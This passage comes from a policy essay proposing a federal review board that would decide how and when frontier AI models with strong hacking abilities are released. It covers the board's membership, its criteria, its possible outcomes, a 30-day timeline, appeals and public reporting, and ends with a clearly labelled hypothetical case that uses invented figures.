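Ball and Frazier preferred a voluntary arrangement in which CAISI would test a model two or three weeks before release and warn CISA if it endangered hospitals, utilities or local governments. CISA's director could then spend money from the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund to help these organizations find and fix weaknesses. The law allows this only if a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently". Ball and Frazier think mass deployment of a model like Mythos would probably qualify, but a general rise in danger is not obviously a specific incident. CISA may also have too few staff to help. The administration proposed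 cutting CISA's 2027 budget by $700 million, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026).

Ball and Frazier expected companies to agree to testing because none wants to be blamed for an attack after skipping a federal test. Developers did cooperate that summer, but only after Lutnick had shown what he could do to them.

A board could still be useful without a new statute. The VEP binds only the government's own agencies, and the president could similarly bar departments from asking a developer to delay a model, or using export controls against one, until the board has considered the case. In June, such an order would have required Lutnick to take the Amazon report to other agencies before he sent the letter.

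### Who sits on the board

Hospitals and water companies depend on Homeland Security to represent them on the charter's board. The Department of Health and Human Services and the Environmental Protection Agency oversee security in those two sectors, so both should have seats. The board would also need a chair. The National Security Council ran the VEP, but Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* notes that the June order gives the council no role. The National Cyber Director is the nearest successor to the White House coordinator the charter put in charge.

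The NSA's position is the hardest problem. Governments gain from flaws they can use for spying, so Ball warned that a government regulator that could restrict releases on its own would have "a massive incentive to hoard models from the public".

This conflict is worse for models than for flaws. When the VEP board discloses a flaw, the NSA can no longer use it wherever people install the patch. But the NSA loses little by voting to delay a model if it keeps its own copy. The wider Defense Department has many models to choose from. In May, according to Just Security, the department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, that opened the way for their technology to run on classified systems.

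The best argument for the NSA's role is that it knows more about attacks than any other agency, and that the VEP has had the same conflict for years but still disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023. This justifies giving the NSA a say in the review, but not its power under the June order to decide which models the review covers.

In a redesigned review, the NSA would test models and advise, while a civilian secretariat would keep the records and apply the threshold. To reduce the reward for delay, no agency could use a model in operations until the first outside defenders had it, and any new flaw found during testing would go straight into the VEP. The president would have to amend NSPM-11, the June memorandum directing national security agencies to get the best models without delay.

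The civilian agencies would need more money to do this work. Ball put CAISI's budget at less than $10 million, and Rosen and Covino want Congress to give it at least $84 million a year. Ball doubts that any agency could keep up even with that much money, and wants publicly licensed private bodies to verify developers' safety claims. Ball is affiliated with a group that has worked on legislation for such bodies. These bodies could measure a model's skill and the strength of its safeguards, but somebody accountable to the public should decide whether a hospital gets access before a bank.

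The board would also need to know what software each industry runs and how fast it can install patches. The Comcast staff point to existing bodies that could help, including the councils through which companies in each sector coordinate with the government. These councils should advise but not vote, because their members would often be deciding whether a competitor gets access.

A board does not prevent political abuse, because all its members answer to the president. Ball asked Democrats to imagine Donald Trump having the power to restrict models, and Republicans to imagine Kamala Harris having it. The Stimson Center adds that restriction concentrates control in a few companies and agencies and diverts money and attention from patching.

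Supporters of a board can reply that power is already concentrated. Anthropic chose its first partners by its own judgement, and Lutnick shut down two models with one letter. A board with published rules would have less freedom than either. RUSI argues that the government can pressure developers more easily when each negotiates with it alone than when all can appeal to a common standard.

The reply is convincing as a comparison with 2026. But the review wouldn't protect a company that a president wants to punish, because the president can replace the officials who vote. That company would need a way to challenge the decision outside the executive branch.

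### What the board weighs

Most of the charter's criteria still apply, but the board would have to make comparisons that the VEP does not require. The harm a model could do matters less than how much the model adds to what attackers can already do with other tools. For spy agencies, the board should count only what they would lose if others had the model too, since the agencies keep their own access either way.

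Ball suggested testing each model in three versions: without any safeguards, with the refusals its developer trained into it, and with the developer's outside filters added. The final score would be an average, possibly weighted. That average could hide what the board most needs to know, so the board should see all three scores. Suppose one model scores 80 without safeguards, 30 with refusals and 10 with filters, while another scores 40 in all three versions. Both average 40, but the first is fairly safe to offer the public and very dangerous if somebody steals it, while the second model's safeguards have no effect.

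Among defenders, the Comcast staff would favour organisations whose disruption would harm the country and those whose technology is especially likely to yield useful findings. A large hospital chain is an example of the first, and the small company that makes its login program is an example of the second. The board should also ask how securely each organisation would handle the model and whether it has the staff to fix what it finds.

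Publishing the criteria would answer the objection that secrecy favours large firms, which saw the current framework while smaller ones did not. In partial defence of the White House, Semafor suggests there may be little to reveal yet because the government is still learning how to evaluate these models. That is a fair reason to change the criteria often, but the government can publish a draft and revise it.

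### More than two outcomes

De Mooy lists five outcomes for models, compared with the VEP's two: proceed, proceed with conditions, limited deployment, a time-limited delay while reviewers gather more evidence, or restriction under a named legal authority. Each decision would come with written reasons tied to published standards. Officials would be unable to invent new kinds of restriction under pressure, as they seemed to do in June.

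Calculations by Landolt and colleagues favoured giving defenders a head start, which supports the middle of this range. The researchers concluded that developers should usually control the order in which people get a model rather than withhold it entirely.

"Limited deployment" can also mean sharing a model's results without sharing the model. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) describes keeping a dangerous AI agent in an isolated, audited copy of a real system. The agent finds and confirms flaws there, and defenders receive suggested patches and tests to check whether a repair works. A water company with two IT workers might gain more from a tested patch than from access to the model. But the developer would see the company's code, so they would need a confidentiality agreement.

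### Thirty days, then release

The VEP gives agencies a few business days for each step because the flaw already exists and someone can describe it in a few pages. Testing a model takes longer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) recommends at least 20 business days for the most basic outside evaluation, the kind suited to minor updates and low-risk models. In that time, testers would probably find only obvious weaknesses.

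A 30-day window contains at most 22 business days, which leaves about two for the decision. That is workable if agencies discuss early results while the tests continue. A model far more capable than its predecessors may need longer. The bounded delay on De Mooy's list would allow the extra time if the board explains what evidence is missing and when it will arrive.

De Mooy wants a fixed maximum length for the review, with the model released when that time expires unless the government invokes a defined legal power and explains why. This would remove the benefit of stalling, because an agency that wanted to keep a model from others would have to persuade the board before day 30.

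An understaffed review could let a harmful model out by running late. The board can still limit the damage from a closed model after release, because the developer can tighten safeguards or shut off access. That isn't possible with an open-weight model, so a statute might allow one short extension for open-weight models if testers have already found a serious danger. A company would still need to know the longest possible wait before it planned a launch.

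### Appeals and later reviews

The charter gives a software maker no way to appeal. De Mooy proposes giving an AI developer written notice of the evidence, the reasoning and the standard, with narrow redactions for national security. The notice would also explain what the developer must do to end the restriction, and the developer could appeal to another government authority.

That authority should not answer to the same president. A federal court would be more independent, but it could take months to decide. A statute could require a court with access to classified evidence to rule within, say, 14 days on whether a restriction should stay in force while the full case continues. Refused applicants need a simpler process, because hundreds might apply. An official who did not make the original decision could reconsider their applications against the published criteria within ten business days.

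The charter's yearly review is too slow for models. If open models match a restricted one in four to seven months, a restriction reviewed only after a year could outlast its purpose by five to eight months. A board should review its decision within 90 days, and sooner if an open model catches up, someone steals the model or finds an easy way around its safeguards, or criminals start using similar abilities. As an example of such criminal use, The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* reports that in May 2026 Google confirmed the first known case in which a criminal used an AI model to find a zero-day, write the exploit and use it in a real attack. The board could tighten or widen access in response to new evidence.

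### What the public would learn

De Mooy asks for yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided, and for prompt public notice of any restriction. The VEP shows that a promise to report is not enough, since the government had released only one of its overdue public appendices by February 2025. De Mooy proposes referring missed reports to an inspector general or Congress. If the lapses continued, the review's authority would expire unless Congress renewed it.

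The figures should help people judge whether restricting access works. Uren suggests tracking how many zero-days each new model finds, how severe they are and whether vendors patch them. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) calls for mandatory publication of overall performance figures, independent audits, and paid access for academic and civil-society researchers. Those researchers could check the government's claims without learning the details of unpatched flaws.

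Publication is easier for models than for flaws. A count of secret flaws might help a rival guess what the NSA has, but customers soon notice anyway when a well-known company delays a launch. Yet the administration seems to have moved toward publishing less. De Mooy cites a report that, days after the June order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the British institute still came out in July.

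### A hypothetical model, day by day

This case is hypothetical, and all its numbers are invented. An American company, Larkfield AI, has trained a closed model called Heron and plans to sell it to the public with safeguards. Congress has given a 12-member review board the power to delay a release. Day 1 is a Monday.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Heron, still in internal use, beats the best open model on the benchmark. Larkfield notifies the secretariat, and outside testers start work |
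| 9 | The testers find the missing length check in the hospitals' login program. The secretariat submits it to the VEP that day |
| 15 | The secretariat sends early results to the board and to Larkfield |
| 22 | The members state their positions |
| 26 | The testers finish, after 20 business days |
| 29 | The board hears from Larkfield and votes |
| 30 | Larkfield receives the decision with written reasons, and the public learns of the restriction |

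The testers report four main results:

- Without safeguards, Heron writes complete exploits for 20 of 50 browser flaws. The best closed model already on sale manages 12, and the best open model 3.
- With every safeguard on, skilled testers still get four of those exploits out of Heron, after about 30 hours of work on each.
- Heron repairs 28 of the 50 flaws well enough to stop every exploit the testers try.
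- An open model will probably match Heron in about five months.

The Defense Department, speaking for the NSA, wants to limit Heron to 20 partners for 90 days, because every extra partner makes a leak more likely. The CIA, the Director of National Intelligence and the Justice Department agree. Commerce wants an immediate public release with safeguards, so that Larkfield does not lose customers to foreign competitors. Homeland Security proposes limiting access for 90 days to 400 vetted partners, including software makers, hospitals and water companies, and then releasing the model publicly.

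The secretariat estimates how many serious break-ins would result from each proposal over the 90 days.

| Proposal | Break-ins by attackers using Heron | Break-ins that defenders left out could have prevented with Heron | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release with safeguards | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 400 partners | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| 20 partners | 1 | 35 | 36 |

By these estimates, the longer list prevents far more break-ins than it causes, though the NSA is right that a shorter list means fewer leaks. Homeland Security's proposal wins seven votes, its own and those of Treasury, State, Energy, Health and Human Services, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Office of Management and Budget. Four members vote for 20 partners and one for immediate release.

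The board's decision gives 400 partners access from day 31 to day 120. Larkfield will also scan software on behalf of small utilities that cannot run Heron themselves, and send them tested patches. The board will review the restriction on day 75. Unless the board votes otherwise, Heron goes on public sale with its safeguards on day 121.

An early open-weight rival could make the staged release worse than immediate release. Suppose a rival as capable as Heron appears 30 days into the restriction, and attackers do as much damage with it as they would have with a publicly released Heron. They would have it for the remaining two-thirds of the period and cause about 27 break-ins. Adding about two from earlier leaks and 15 at the defenders left out gives a total of about 43, slightly more than the 40 under immediate release. But if the board met and lifted the restriction the day the rival appeared,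 the defenders left out would go without Heron for one month instead of three. The total would fall to about 33, and the staged release would still be better.

Even if no rival appeared, a different estimate of how well the safeguards deter criminals could reverse the result. The figure of 40 break-ins depends on how many criminals would spend 30 hours getting each exploit out of Heron. If only a third as many did, immediate release would lead to about 13 break-ins, compared with 20 with 400 partners, and Commerce would have been right.
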